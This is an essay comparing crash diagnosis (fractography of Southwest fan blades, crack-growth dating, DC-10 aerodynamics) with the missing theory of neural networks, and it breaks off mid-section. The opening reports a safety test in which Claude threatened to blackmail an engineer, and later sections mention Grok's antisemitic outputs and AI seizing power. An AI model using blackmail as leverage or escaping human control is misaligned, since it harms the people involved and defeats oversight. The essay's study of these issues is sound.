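# Physical theory in crash diagnosis and the missing theory of neural networks

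## The argument and the terms it uses

Failure analysis is the branch of engineering that works out why a part broke. When an aircraft bolt snaps, a laboratory can often report that it broke by fatigue, that the crack started at a particular groove, and that it had been growing for many flights before the accident. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fail too. Their failures are easier to study in one respect, because the developer has every number in the network and can rerun the same failure on demand. But the developer may be unable to say why the network gave a harmful answer. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) describes a safety test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to fictional emails, and Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. At the time, Anthropic could not fully explain why.

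Several writers on AI safety attribute this difference to theory. Physics and materials science link the causes of a fracture to the marks they leave, but no comparable science exists for the inside of a trained network. People often state the argument loosely, so this section defines the terms first.

### Loads and cracks

Stress is force divided by the area that carries it. A bolt with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, holding a pull of 20,000 newtons (roughly the weight of a two-tonne car), carries an average stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre. Engineers call it overstress when a single load exceeds a part's remaining strength and breaks it at once.

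The average stress can be misleading because stress concentrates at the bottom of a groove, where it can reach several times the average. The sharper the groove, the higher the stress. A crack is the extreme case, a gap in the metal with a tip so sharp that the metal just ahead of it carries far more than its share, even under a modest load.

A load cycle is one rise and fall of the load. An airliner's cabin goes through one on each flight, as the air pressure inside builds up and drops again. Once a crack exists, each cycle can lengthen it slightly, even if the load never comes near the strength of the part. Engineers call this growth fatigue. As the crack grows, less sound metal remains to carry the load, until what is left cannot bear an ordinary load. A fatigue failure therefore usually ends in overstress, and the broken surface shows marks of both. Fatigue, overstress and corrosion are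 failure mechanisms, meaning processes by which a part fails.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A typical unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and this output is called an activation. Activations change with the inputs, while the weights stay fixed after training. A large language model has billions of weights, and it computes a probability for each possible next word fragment in any text it receives.

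No engineer picks the weights. They start out random, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains for newcomers, and training then nudges each of them, over and over, according to whether it raised or lowered the probability of the correct answer. In symbols, the basic rule is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the network's error on the current examples, the fraction is the rate at which that error changes as the weight changes, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Engineers write this rule, lay out the network and choose the data. Whatever procedure the network ends up using to answer questions comes out of the nudging. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likes a phrase of his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

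A complete list of a neural network's weights explains very little about how the network works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates this by contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, and roughly what would happen if you changed one, because they had put each number there for a purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the book. They compare the weights of a trained network to the atoms of a car's differential. Someone who wanted to know how the gears turn would learn nothing from a correct and complete description of the atoms.

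They also separate the question of what a network is computing at the moment from the question of why it computes that. Its activations bear on the first and its weights on the second. Most research so far has studied the activations. A good crash report answers the equivalent of both questions, for example that the bolt cracked from a groove and that a worn cutting tool made the groove.

### The argument in four lines

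No single author sets the argument out exactly like this, but put together it runs:

1. Diagnosing a failure requires laws that link causes to the traces they leave.
2. The physical parts of an aircraft have such laws.
3. Trained neural networks do not.
4. So failures of networks teach less than crashes do.

"Teach" here means to provide knowledge that applies to the next case. Suppose a laboratory finds that a groove caused fatigue in an aircraft bolt. Operators of other aircraft with the same bolt then know what to inspect, and the manufacturer has reason to expect a smoother bolt to last longer, because the law connecting grooves to cracks holds for other bolts of that alloy. Suppose instead that a developer finds a prompt that makes a model give a harmful answer. The developer can train the model against that prompt, but without a law, nobody can tell which other prompts would set off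 the same process, or whether the training removed the process or only hid it in the cases tested.

The opening claim is the weak point, because people often diagnose faults without any theory, by changing one thing at a time until the fault goes away. This method suits neural networks unusually well because they are easy to copy and every run can start from the same state, whereas investigators cannot crash the same aircraft repeatedly. The conclusion therefore follows only if repeated experiments cannot make up for the missing laws. How far they can is an empirical question that depends on how well their results hold for untested inputs.

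### What a theory of parts does

A theory of parts is a body of tested laws about what each kind of part does, how it can fail and what trace each kind of failure leaves. It does four jobs for an investigator:

- it lists the possible failure mechanisms;
- it links each mechanism to a trace;
- it supplies constants measured on other specimens;
- it predicts what a new test will show.

For the broken bolt, the list of mechanisms lets the laboratory argue by elimination. If a steel bolt can break in only so many ways, the laboratory can identify the mechanism by ruling out all the others. The link between mechanisms and traces makes this possible, since fatigue often leaves microscopic ridges called striations on the surface and a single overload does not. To work out how long the crack took to grow, the laboratory needs constants. The Paris law, a fitted formula for crack growth per load cycle,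 contains constants that other people have already measured on test pieces of the same alloy, so the laboratory does not have to get them from the broken bolt. The prediction then gives the laboratory a way to refute the whole diagnosis. If the groove was the cause, new bolts with the same groove should crack on a test rig after roughly the calculated number of cycles.

Nuclear physics offers a good example of both prediction and an incomplete list. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same online supplement, recounts how Enrico Fermi ran a stack of uranium and graphite under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. Before his team pulled a control rod out another twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without leveling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. Smaller stacks had not behaved like that, so experience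 with them would not have been enough to predict this. Fermi knew that each generation of neutrons was now producing 1.0006 times as many in the next, and that a further increase of about 0.65 percent would make the reaction uncontrollable.

The same account also describes Castle Bravo, a later test of a thermonuclear weapon that gave three times the expected yield. Its designers had wrongly treated one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel as inert. They therefore left a reaction out of their calculations, and good figures for the reactions they knew about could not make up for that.

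For a neural network, the four jobs would require a list of the ways a model can come to give a false or harmful answer, a recognisable pattern in the activations or weights for each one, quantities that carry over from one network to another, and predictions of how a network will behave on inputs it has not been tested on.

### Who makes the argument

Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, makes the argument through the history of the field. Early AI researchers looked for a working theory of cognition and did not find one. Their successors got results by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which does not require such a theory. Soares is asking for the fourth job, prediction. He writes that the understanding needed to predict a network's odd errors in advance is "currently mostly absent", though he credits some researchers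 with exceptions. People who had this understanding could demonstrate it, he writes, by hand-writing small programs that do part of what a trained network does, or by finding a network's weaknesses through reasoning instead of trial and error.

However, Soares does not think a theory would be enough. He expects better understanding to make AI more powerful before it makes AI safer, and he doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from false ones. The theory would also have to hold the first time an AI really could seize power, in conditions no laboratory can reproduce. He points out that Newtonian mechanics passed every test for a very long time but would still misdirect a probe travelling near the speed of light.

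Yudkowsky and Soares titled Chapter 11 of their book "An Alchemy, Not a Science", which summarizes the argument. Their clearest example of a failed repair is in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, tried changing the standing instructions that Grok receives before each user's text, then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. He had a known trigger and a suspected location but no mechanism, which is roughly where a diagnosis would begin.

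Clara Collier makes a fair objection to the comparison with alchemy in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book. She writes that real alchemical texts are painfully specific and read like laboratory notes. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in a footnote to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He says alchemists had plenty of observations and working recipes, but no way to know which new recipes would work and why. He suggests a politer comparison with metallurgists before the twentieth century, who recorded which mixtures and temperatures gave good metal without understanding its crystal structure. This comparison is more interesting than he makes it, because metallurgists later learned to explain broken bolts.

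Yudkowsky's post is mainly about projects that allow only one attempt, and he counts building an AI far more capable than people among them. Some of his examples failed even though the people involved had a theory to work from. He notes that the Chernobyl reactor exploded although its designers had a written account, based on first principles, of why it was not supposed to. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, although its engineers knew all the relevant physics. The best guess afterwards was that a valve had leaked and let fuel and oxidiser vapours collect in the feed lines for eleven months. Yudkowsky concludes that such projects remain very hard even with good science. But both cases also support the argument about diagnosis. When a theory is written down, people can see where an accident contradicts it, and NASA's engineers could name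 a likely valve without any wreckage.

Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* comes closest to describing a theory of parts at work. Byrnes spent about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose staff built, among other things, instruments for the Parker Solar Probe. Such teams model how the tolerances of each component affect the performance of the whole device. They compare test measurements with these models even when the device passes, because a mismatch may reveal something the models left out. Their component for the probe worked in the sun's corona on the first attempt. No such models exist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do more or less anything a capable person can, and Byrnes thinks the field is nowhere close to having them.

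His second complaint, which is easy to confuse with the first, is that AGI lacks a specification. Engineers know exactly what a bridge should do, but nobody could write down what an AGI running an innovative company should do on a given day. Even a perfect theory of networks would not supply that specification. The lack of one matters less for diagnosing a blackmail threat, which everyone can recognise as a failure.

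In a discussion below the post, Byrnes explains why he wants understanding and not just high success rates. A car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail almost every time in cold rain. Only someone who understands how the car works can predict how the rain will affect it. This is probably the best argument that repetition cannot replace laws, although it does not establish how much the next situation will differ from those already tested.

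The claim that networks lack such laws has wide support, even among the people who build them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament in 2023 that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, publicly rejected this, and that a partner at the firm later admitted it was untrue. By September 2026, every leading laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

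Some diagnosis is still possible without a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a 2024 demonstration by the research laboratory Transluce, in which a small model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activations associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9, and when they suppressed those activations the model answered correctly. They had found a trace and confirmed it with a test, but they had no list of the other ways a model can get a comparison wrong and no constants they could apply to the next model.

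### Three questions that people run together

The best-known reply came from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, in response to a December 2017 talk that likened machine learning to alchemy (Synced). He said that working technology has almost always come before its theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. On this view, a missing theory is normal for a young field, and the remedy is to work on one.

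LeCun and Soares can both be right, because they are answering different questions. One is whether a theory of trained networks exists now, and the other is whether such a theory is possible. The premise that networks lack such laws concerns only the first. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network by finding meaningful patterns and connections inside it, has had poor results because of a flawed basic assumption. Even if that is correct, it rules out only one route to a theory. Others remain open, including "learning mechanics", a quantitative theory of training that researchers proposed in 2026.

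A third question is whether a theory will come in time, and the disagreement is mostly about speed. In 2025 Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and they doubt that it can catch up while each generation of models is so much more complex than the last. By guessing a fraction, though, they treat the goal as reachable. The deadline also depends on who would use the theory. Yudkowsky and Byrnes need it before anyone builds an AI that people could not stop, while a company that wants to know why its chatbot threatened someone could use it whenever it arrived.

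## How a fracture surface shows why a part broke

On 27 August 2016, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 flying from New Orleans to Orlando was climbing through 31,000 feet when a fan blade in its left engine broke off at the root. Debris punched a hole in the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but the crew landed at Pensacola and nobody was hurt. On 17 April 2018, a blade broke in the same way on another Southwest 737, flight 1380. A piece of the engine's cover hit the fuselage beside a window, the window came out, and a passenger died.

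Both engines were CFM56-7Bs, made by CFM International, a partnership between General Electric and the French company Safran. CFM had delivered about 356,000 fan blades for this type, and none had broken at the root before 2016. *Fan Blade Fatigue Fractures in CFM56-7B Engines* (Fox, Rossey and Raguet, 2023) describes the laboratory work on both blades. Fox works for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, and the other two work for General Electric and Safran. Their case is a good test of fractography, the study of broken surfaces, because they had plenty of evidence and still could not answer every question.

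### Preserving the surface and finding the origin

The evidence on a fracture surface consists of ridges and pits, many of them smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and careless handling destroys it. A McGraw Hill textbook tells investigators never to touch the broken faces or fit them back together, because rubbing wipes out the marks. The two sides of a crack can also rub together while the part is still in service. In blade 23, which broke in 2016, this had obliterated most of the fine detail near the crack's starting point.

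Laboratories examine a part before they clean it because the dirt may be evidence. On blade 23, the protective coating had come off part of the root, and the bare patch carried grey lubricant with brush strokes in it. A mechanic must have brushed lubricant onto a blade that had already lost some of its coating. The NTSB laboratory photographed everything as it arrived before cleaning the fracture, first by pressing acetate tape onto it and peeling the tape off, then with an ultrasonic bath of acetone.

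Investigators next look for the crack's origin. Cracks spread outward, so their marks point back to where they began. Steps in the metal fan out from the origin, which is surrounded by crack arrest lines, visible curves where growth conditions changed. Where several small cracks start at slightly different levels and then join, they leave short steps called ratchet marks. On blade 23, these marks led to several origins close together on one side of the dovetail, the flared root that slots into the fan disk. The origins were about two inches from the dovetail's front edge, in the area where the load was greatest according to stress calculations.

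### The marks that each mechanism leaves

Ellsworth and Spies (2019), in *SEM*, list four main ways metal fractures: dimple rupture, cleavage, fatigue and decohesive rupture. They illustrate the first two with bolts of the same mild steel. A bolt broken at room temperature has a surface covered in tiny cups, while one broken after cooling in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, has flat, featureless faces. Since the steel is the same, the different marks come from the way each bolt broke.

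The cups, or dimples, form when ductile metal, which stretches before it breaks, is overstressed. As the load pulls the metal apart, small holes open inside it, usually around hard particles. The holes grow until they meet, and the break runs through them, leaving half of each hole on each face. Lynch and Moutsos write in *A Brief History of Fractography* that the shape of the dimples shows the direction of the load. A straight pull leaves round dimples, while tearing and shearing leave elongated ones. The elongated dimples point the same way on the two faces after tearing and in opposite directions after shearing.

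Cleavage is a brittle fracture that splits a metal's crystals along particular planes. Each crystal leaves a flat facet, crossed by fine steps that merge in the direction the crack was travelling. Engineers can rely on these marks without fully understanding what produces them. Lynch and Moutsos point out that the classic energy calculation for brittle fracture predicts the wrong plane for iron and similar metals, and they offer only a possible explanation.

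Metal consists of many crystals, called grains, packed together. If something weakens the boundaries between grains, a crack can follow those boundaries and leave the shapes of whole grains visible on the fracture surface. Ellsworth and Spies attribute this type of fracture, called decohesive rupture, to reactive surroundings, with examples such as hydrogen, sulfur, phosphorus and chloride. It is a common sign of some forms of corrosion. But impurities inside the metal can also weaken the boundaries, and Lynch and Moutsos note that less than a single layer of impurity atoms can be enough. A fracture along the boundaries therefore shows that they were weak, but an investigator needs other evidence to determine what weakened them.

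Fatigue leaves striations because each load cycle forms a ridge at the crack tip. When the load rises, the tip moves forward and becomes blunt as the metal around it slips. When the load falls, the metal squeezes back and sharpens the tip again, leaving the ridge. A single heavy load has no such cycle, so it leaves no series of ridges. Arrest lines are much larger and often visible to the naked eye. They form when conditions change for the crack as a whole, for example when the stress level or the surroundings change, or when the part goes unused for a long time.

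A mechanism does not always leave its usual trace. Lynch and Moutsos describe a 1972 experiment in which high-strength steel cracked gradually in hydrogen gas at high stress intensity, and dimples completely covered the fracture surface. Someone who looked only at the dimples could mistake this for a simple overload, so a sound diagnosis uses several traces together.

The visible and microscopic features of the fracture on blade 23 agreed well. Part of the fracture was smooth, met the surface at a right angle and had a curved edge, which suggested gradual crack growth. The rest was matte grey with raised lips, as in an overload. Under the electron microscope, the smooth part had striations that became patchier with depth, and beyond its edge the surface changed abruptly to dimples. A fatigue crack had grown until the remaining metal could no longer hold the blade, and the blade then broke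 during an ordinary climb.

### How fast a crack grows

In symbols, the Paris law is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = C\,(\Delta K)^m$$

Here $a$ is the length of the crack and $N$ is the number of load cycles, so the left side is the crack's growth per cycle. $K$ is the stress intensity, which measures how severely the load strains the metal around the crack tip, and $\Delta K$ is the difference between its highest and lowest values in one cycle. $C$ and $m$ are constants that engineers measure on test pieces, and they vary with the alloy, the temperature and the surroundings.

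For a simple crack,

$$\Delta K = Y\,\Delta\sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

where $\Delta\sigma$ is the range of the stress in each cycle and $Y$ is a factor for the shape of the part and the crack. Suppose $m = 3$. If the stress range doubles while the crack stays the same length, $\Delta K$ doubles too, and the growth per cycle rises by a factor of $2^3 = 8$. A crack that would have taken 80,000 flights to cross a part now takes 10,000. Small errors matter as well, since a stress range only 10 percent higher than the designers assumed makes the crack grow a third faster.

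Under the same load, a crack four times as long has twice the $\Delta K$, so with $m = 3$ it grows eight times as fast. A fatigue crack can therefore spend most of its life too small to notice and then cross the rest of the part fairly quickly. The law holds in the middle of that life. Very small cracks may hardly grow, and cracks close to the final break grow faster than the formula predicts.

Engineers mainly use the law to predict how a crack will grow, for example to decide how often to inspect a part. Reconstructing how a crack grew is easier in one way, because striations record how far it moved, so engineers don't have to calculate that from the load.

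### Dating the crack in blade 23

A typical fracture has thousands of striations, so analysts estimate the total instead of counting each one. *Fatigue in the Aerospace Industry* (Cherolis, 2008) describes the usual method. The analyst photographs small areas at several depths, measures the number of striations per inch in each, and plots that number against depth. The area under a curve through those points gives an estimate of the total.

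Fox and colleagues did this along two paths across blade 23, with about 10 to 20 striations in each image. They fitted the curve in Microsoft Excel and got

$$\rho(x) = 9029.9\,x^{-0.656}$$

where $x$ is the depth in inches and $\rho$ is the number of striations per inch. At a depth of 0.1 inch this gives about 41,000 per inch, so the crack was advancing by roughly 0.6 micrometres at a time. At 0.228 inch, the depth of the last clear arrest line, each advance was a little over one micrometre.

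To get the number of striations between two depths, they integrated the curve, starting at 0.0005 inch:

$$N=\int_{0.0005}^{0.228} 9029.9\,x^{-0.656}\,dx=\frac{9029.9}{0.344}\left(0.228^{0.344}-0.0005^{0.344}\right)$$

The fraction is about 26,250 and the bracket is about 0.601 − 0.073 = 0.528, so $N$ is about 13,900, which they round to 14,000. In these blades one striation generally corresponds to one flight, so the crack had taken about 14,000 flights to reach the last clear arrest line.

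At regular intervals, mechanics take the blades out, clean and lubricate the roots, and put them back, which changes the stress on the dovetail. Fox and colleagues suspected that each arrest line marked one of these relubrications. If so, the number of striations between two lines should match the number of flights between two relubrications in the maintenance records, and they report that it did.

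Anyone can repeat a rough version of the check, because NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* gives the depths of the four lines. Integrating the same curve between them produces these figures:

| Stretch of crack | Depth in inches | Flights, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 to line 2 | 0.072 to 0.093 | about 980 |
| Line 2 to line 3 | 0.093 to 0.139 | about 1,720 |
| Line 3 to line 4 | 0.139 to 0.228 | about 2,470 |

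According to the records, mechanics relubricated the blades 13 times after the 2007 overhaul, on average about once every 1,270 flights. The NTSB saw a possible fifth line, faint and incomplete, between lines 3 and 4. If that line is real, the last stretch in the table, which otherwise looks far too long, covers two intervals averaging about 1,235 flights. In the records, the interval that ended with the last relubrication was 1,293 flights.

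This is strong evidence because the two sources are independent. The mechanics who filled in the maintenance log didn't know about the crack, and the log had no effect on how the striations formed. The striations are also closer together just after each line than just before it, as expected if fresh lubricant had reduced the friction and slowed the crack for a while.

Most of the 13 relubrications left no identifiable line. Some happened before the crack existed, and others probably left marks in the shallow part of the crack, where rubbing had destroyed the detail.

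Past the fourth line, the striations became too scattered to measure reliably, and they disappeared beyond 0.32 inch, although the crack continued to a depth of 0.695 inch. Fox and colleagues therefore used the maintenance records to estimate that the last stage lasted about 1,000 flights, which brought the total to about 15,000. The NTSB's exact figure for the time since the last relubrication is 1,396 flights, which hardly changes the total.

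They were right not to extend the curve. Integrating it from the fourth line to the full depth would give about 7,400 more flights, roughly five times as many as the records allow. By then the crack was growing partly by a form of cleavage, so a formula fitted to the earlier growth no longer described it. On these figures, the crack grew through the last two-thirds of its depth in less than a tenth of its life.

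### The crack that was already there

The blade from flight 1380 had broken in almost the same place and had six arrest lines. The counts between them again closely matched the relubrication records. The total was higher, at about 20,000 flights of crack growth.

A repair shop overhauled the blade in 2012, stripping its coating and checking the metal for cracks with a fluorescent dye that seeps into any opening at the surface. The blade flew 10,712 times between the overhaul and the accident. Because the crack took 20,000 flights to grow, it must have been there at the overhaul, when it was already more than 9,000 flights old.

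The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported an estimate, worked back from the striations, that the crack measured about 1/16 of an inch (1.6 millimetres) at the time of the inspection. The newspaper also reported that the crack started 20,000 flights into the blade's life, whereas the later figures imply about 12,600. Either way, the crack formed before the overhaul, which came at about 21,900 flights.

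Investigators are less sure why the shop missed the crack. The NTSB's case summary, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380*, lists the reasons as unknown. Its investigation slides, *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization*, state that the dye test probably could not have detected the crack. Striations can date a crack and help to estimate its size, but they don't show what an inspector did at the time.

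### How wrong a count can be

The conclusion that the 2018 blade's crack started before the overhaul would hold even if the estimate of 20,000 were much too high. For the crack to have started after the overhaul, the true figure would have to be below 10,712, just over half the estimate.

Published tests suggest much smaller errors than that. In *Quantitative Assessment of Fatigue Crack Growth Path on Propagation Cycle Estimation*, Bowry, Glover and colleagues studied fractures in a titanium engine part that had cracked on a test rig. One crack turned a corner, and measuring it in a straight line underestimated its length by 23 percent. Even with better measurements, the choice of path around the corner changed the estimated number of cycles by 4 to 15 percent. Counting only the first, straight half of a crack and extending the curve over the rest changed the estimate by about 2 percent at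 most. Extending a curve evidently works when the crack keeps growing in the same way, but the crack in blade 23 did not.

*Development of a software-aided approach to increase the accuracy and efficiency* describes a more direct test by the Southwest Research Institute, an engineering laboratory. Its staff grew a crack under a known series of loads, then measured the striations with software and compared the result with the true values. The two agreed to within 20 percent. The staff also describe the usual manual method as laborious and prone to error.

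A different kind of error arises when one striation does not correspond to one cycle. Lynch and Moutsos explain that the one-to-one rule holds only at intermediate values of $\Delta K$. Within that range it has good experimental support. In 1958 Ryder repeatedly applied 18 equal loads and then a different load to an aluminium alloy, and the fracture had 18 small striations between each pair of large ones. In a later test, also on an aluminium alloy, 100 cycles left only 40 striations. At low stress intensity, the spacing in many materials stops shrinking at between 80 and 300 nanometres, even though the crack advances by less than that per cycle. The cause is unsettled, and Fiorentin, Dantas and colleagues still call the relation controversial in *Relation Between Striations Spacing and Fatigue Crack Growth Rates*.

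Au and Ke (1981), in *Correlation Between Fatigue Crack Growth Rate and Fatigue Striation Spacing*, found that striation spacing in a steel matched crack growth well when the crack advanced by 0.1 to 1 micrometre per cycle. The curve fitted to blade 23 stays within those limits from a depth of about 0.006 inch to about 0.2 inch. Spacing therefore seems to be a reliable guide to growth for most of the depth that Fox and colleagues counted, although titanium may not behave exactly like steel.

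The flight count is less certain for the shallowest part of the crack. At the starting depth of 0.0005 inch, the curve gives a striation spacing of about 19 nanometres, far below the usual minimum. Roughly 2,100 of the 14,000 flights come from depths where the curve gives a spacing under 80 nanometres, so that part of the total depends more on the shape of the curve than on visible striations. If some early cycles left no striation, cracks of this kind are older than the counts indicate, which would strengthen the case that the 2018 crack came before the overhaul.

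The margin for error is smaller for the 2016 blade. It had flown 17,956 times since its last overhaul, in 2007. The NTSB subtracted the estimated 15,000 flights of crack growth and concluded that the crack began about 3,000 flights after the overhaul. If the true number was 20 percent higher, or 18,000, the crack was already there during the overhaul. The agreement with the relubrication records makes an error of that size less likely, but it tests only the deeper part of the crack, where the count was already most reliable.

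### Why the cracks began

To explain why a crack started, investigators need to know the condition of the surface at the time. In blade 23, the rubbing had destroyed much of that evidence. Fox and colleagues saw no flaw in the metal around the origin, but the rubbing could have erased a small one. They therefore relied heavily on other blades.

Blade 24 came from the same batch of forgings as blade 23 and had similar damage to its coating. It looked sound under an optical microscope, but the laboratory cut through it where blade 23 had cracked and found a crack hidden under intact coating. Further tests found cracks in five more of the engine's blades. Examining other engines then ruled out several explanations, because cracked blades were found at other airlines, in other forging batches and in more than one version of the design, and some had coatings that met the specification.

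Many of the blades had a similar change in surface stress. Workers bombard the blades with small metal shot during manufacture and again at each overhaul. This process, called shot peening, leaves the surface in compression, which helps prevent cracks from starting. X-ray measurements showed that the blades had lost much of this compression. On blades from the 2016 engine, about 80 percent of the tested spots had less compression than expected. Two similar blades that the laboratory obtained from other engines had normal compression and no cracks.

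The blade from flight 1380 also had normal compression when it was measured, but the shop had peened it again in 2012, thousands of flights after the crack started. The measurement therefore described the repaired surface, not the one that had cracked. The same was true of the other cracked blades with normal readings, so the readings do not show that the cracks started in normal surfaces. Nobody can know what the original surfaces of those blades were like. Loss of compression was not enough by itself to produce a large crack. All nine blades the laboratories measured from the 2016 engine had abnormal readings, but inspections detected no crack in several of them.

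Fox and colleagues then asked what had removed the compression, and considered three causes:

- **Loss of surface metal.** This should have left a step at the edge of the treated area, and they found none.
- **Heat.** Workers spray the coating on hot, and CFM showed in tests that spraying without proper cooling could produce the same effect. Investigators visited the shop that had done the work but found no conclusive evidence of overheating. Its equipment, methods and staff had changed over the years.
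- **High stress in service.** Early in the engine's history nobody had to lubricate the blades regularly, and dry blades suffer more friction. But some of the cracked blades had received lubricant at regular intervals all their lives, and the stress analysis suggested that service loads alone were probably not enough.

In its report on the 2016 accident, the NTSB leans towards service stress, while Fox and colleagues conclude only that several factors may have contributed. The NTSB formally found that the crack began because stresses in the dovetail were higher than expected. That finding is compatible with either view and does not establish why the compression was lost.

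Maintenance also played a part in the 2016 case. Each dovetail sits against a thin metal liner called a shim, and the wear on blade 23's shim was a mirror image of the damaged coating. Mechanics had fitted that shim at one of the last two relubrications, so the coating was already missing by then. Under the maintenance manual, a blade with that much damage could make only 50 more flights before it had to be removed for overhaul, but blade 23 made 1,396 flights after the last relubrication.

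### The method against the four jobs

Fractography did two of the four jobs of a theory of parts well in explaining how the blades broke. It listed the possible mechanisms and linked each to a trace. Striations ruled out a single overload, and the dimples beyond them showed where the final overload began. Fractography did these jobs less well in explaining why the surface had lost its compression. Investigators had a list of possible causes, but heat and high contact stress can both leave a relaxed surface, and no trace on the blades distinguished between them.

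The laboratory borrowed basic knowledge from earlier work, namely what a striation is and when it is reasonable to count one per flight. Constants from other specimens mattered less. Fox and colleagues fitted the numbers 9029.9 and −0.656 to blade 23 and used other values for other cracks, so these numbers are not general properties of titanium. They also do not follow from the Paris law in its simplest form. With $m = 3$ and an even stress, growth per cycle would rise with depth to the power 1.5, but in blade 23 it rose only to the power 0.656, probably because the stress was highest at the surface of the dovetail and fell off further in.

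The diagnosis proved useful for predicting cracks in other blades. Once investigators knew that cracks could grow under the coating, CFM added an eddy current test, which uses electric currents to detect cracks at or near the surface, to every overhaul. It also developed an ultrasonic test that works through the coating and doesn't require removing the engine from the wing. By August 2019 these tests had found 15 more cracked blades, all with much smaller cracks than those in the two blades that broke. Most of the cracks were on the same side of the dovetail and near the same edge. Regulators eventually required an ultrasonic test every 1,600 flights for blades that had flown at least 17,000 times. On blade 23's growth curve, a crack a tenth of an inch deep would take about 5,300 more flights to break the blade, so inspectors following that schedule would have had three chances to find it.

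But CFM had introduced both tests before the flight 1380 accident, and they did not prevent it. Inspectors first gave priority to blades that had flown the most since their last overhaul, which made sense because the crack in an earlier accident seemed to have started after the overhaul. The blade that broke in 2018 would have looked much less urgent by that measure, since it had flown 10,712 times since its overhaul, against 17,956 for blade 23. As more evidence came in, the priority moved to the oldest blades, whatever their overhaul history.

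The original design calculations were further off. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, CFM had designed the blades to last at least 100,000 flights. The two that broke had lasted about 38,000 and 33,000 flights, and another blade had cracked after fewer than 20,000. After the first accident, CFM recalculated the loads and found higher peak stresses in the dovetail than it had predicted.

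## How aerodynamics explains what an aircraft did

Both Southwest 737s reached an airport after a fan blade broke. Aircraft can survive a lot of damage, so an investigator who knows why a part failed must still explain what the aircraft did afterwards. On 25 May 1979, the left engine of American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10, tore away during takeoff from Chicago, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing. The same thing happened to UPS flight 2976 in 2025. A DC-10 can climb on two of its three engines, and flight 191 climbed for 20 seconds. Then it rolled left until its wings were past vertical and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

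The explanation in NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. DC-10-10, N110AA, Chicago-O'Hare International Airport* (1979) depends on how a wing's lift changes with speed.

### Lift and stall

The lift equation is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V^2 S\,C_L$$

where $L$ is the lift, $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ is the speed of the wing through the air and $S$ is the wing's area. $C_L$, the lift coefficient, is a single number that covers everything else, mainly the shape of the wing and its angle to the oncoming air. According to NASA's *Lift Equation*, engineers can calculate this coefficient for some simple shapes at small angles, but they usually have to measure it.

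Because the speed is squared, a wing that slows to half its speed keeps only a quarter of its lift if nothing else changes. Pilots make up for lost speed by raising the nose, which increases the wing's angle to the air and therefore $C_L$. On a typical wing this works up to about 15 degrees. Beyond that angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and $C_L$ falls. This is a stall, and it can happen with every engine running.

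In level flight the lift equals the aircraft's weight, $W$. The slowest possible speed is the one at which the wing needs its largest coefficient, $C_{L,\max}$, to hold that weight up:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho V_s^2 S\,C_{L,\max} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_s = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho S\,C_{L,\max}}}$$

$V_s$ is the stall speed. If damage lowers a wing's largest coefficient and the other quantities stay the same, the stall speed rises, and the two stall speeds show how much lift the wing has lost:

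$$\frac{C_{L,\max}^{\text{damaged}}}{C_{L,\max}^{\text{intact}}} = \left(\frac{V_s^{\text{intact}}}{V_s^{\text{damaged}}}\right)^2$$

### Why flight 191 rolled

Slats are panels along the front edge of a wing. Pilots extend them for takeoff because they raise the largest lift coefficient the wing can reach. According to the NTSB, only hydraulic fluid trapped in their lines locked the DC-10's slats in place. When the pylon tore away, it cut those lines, the fluid escaped, and the air pushed the left wing's outer slats back in, while the right wing's slats stayed out.

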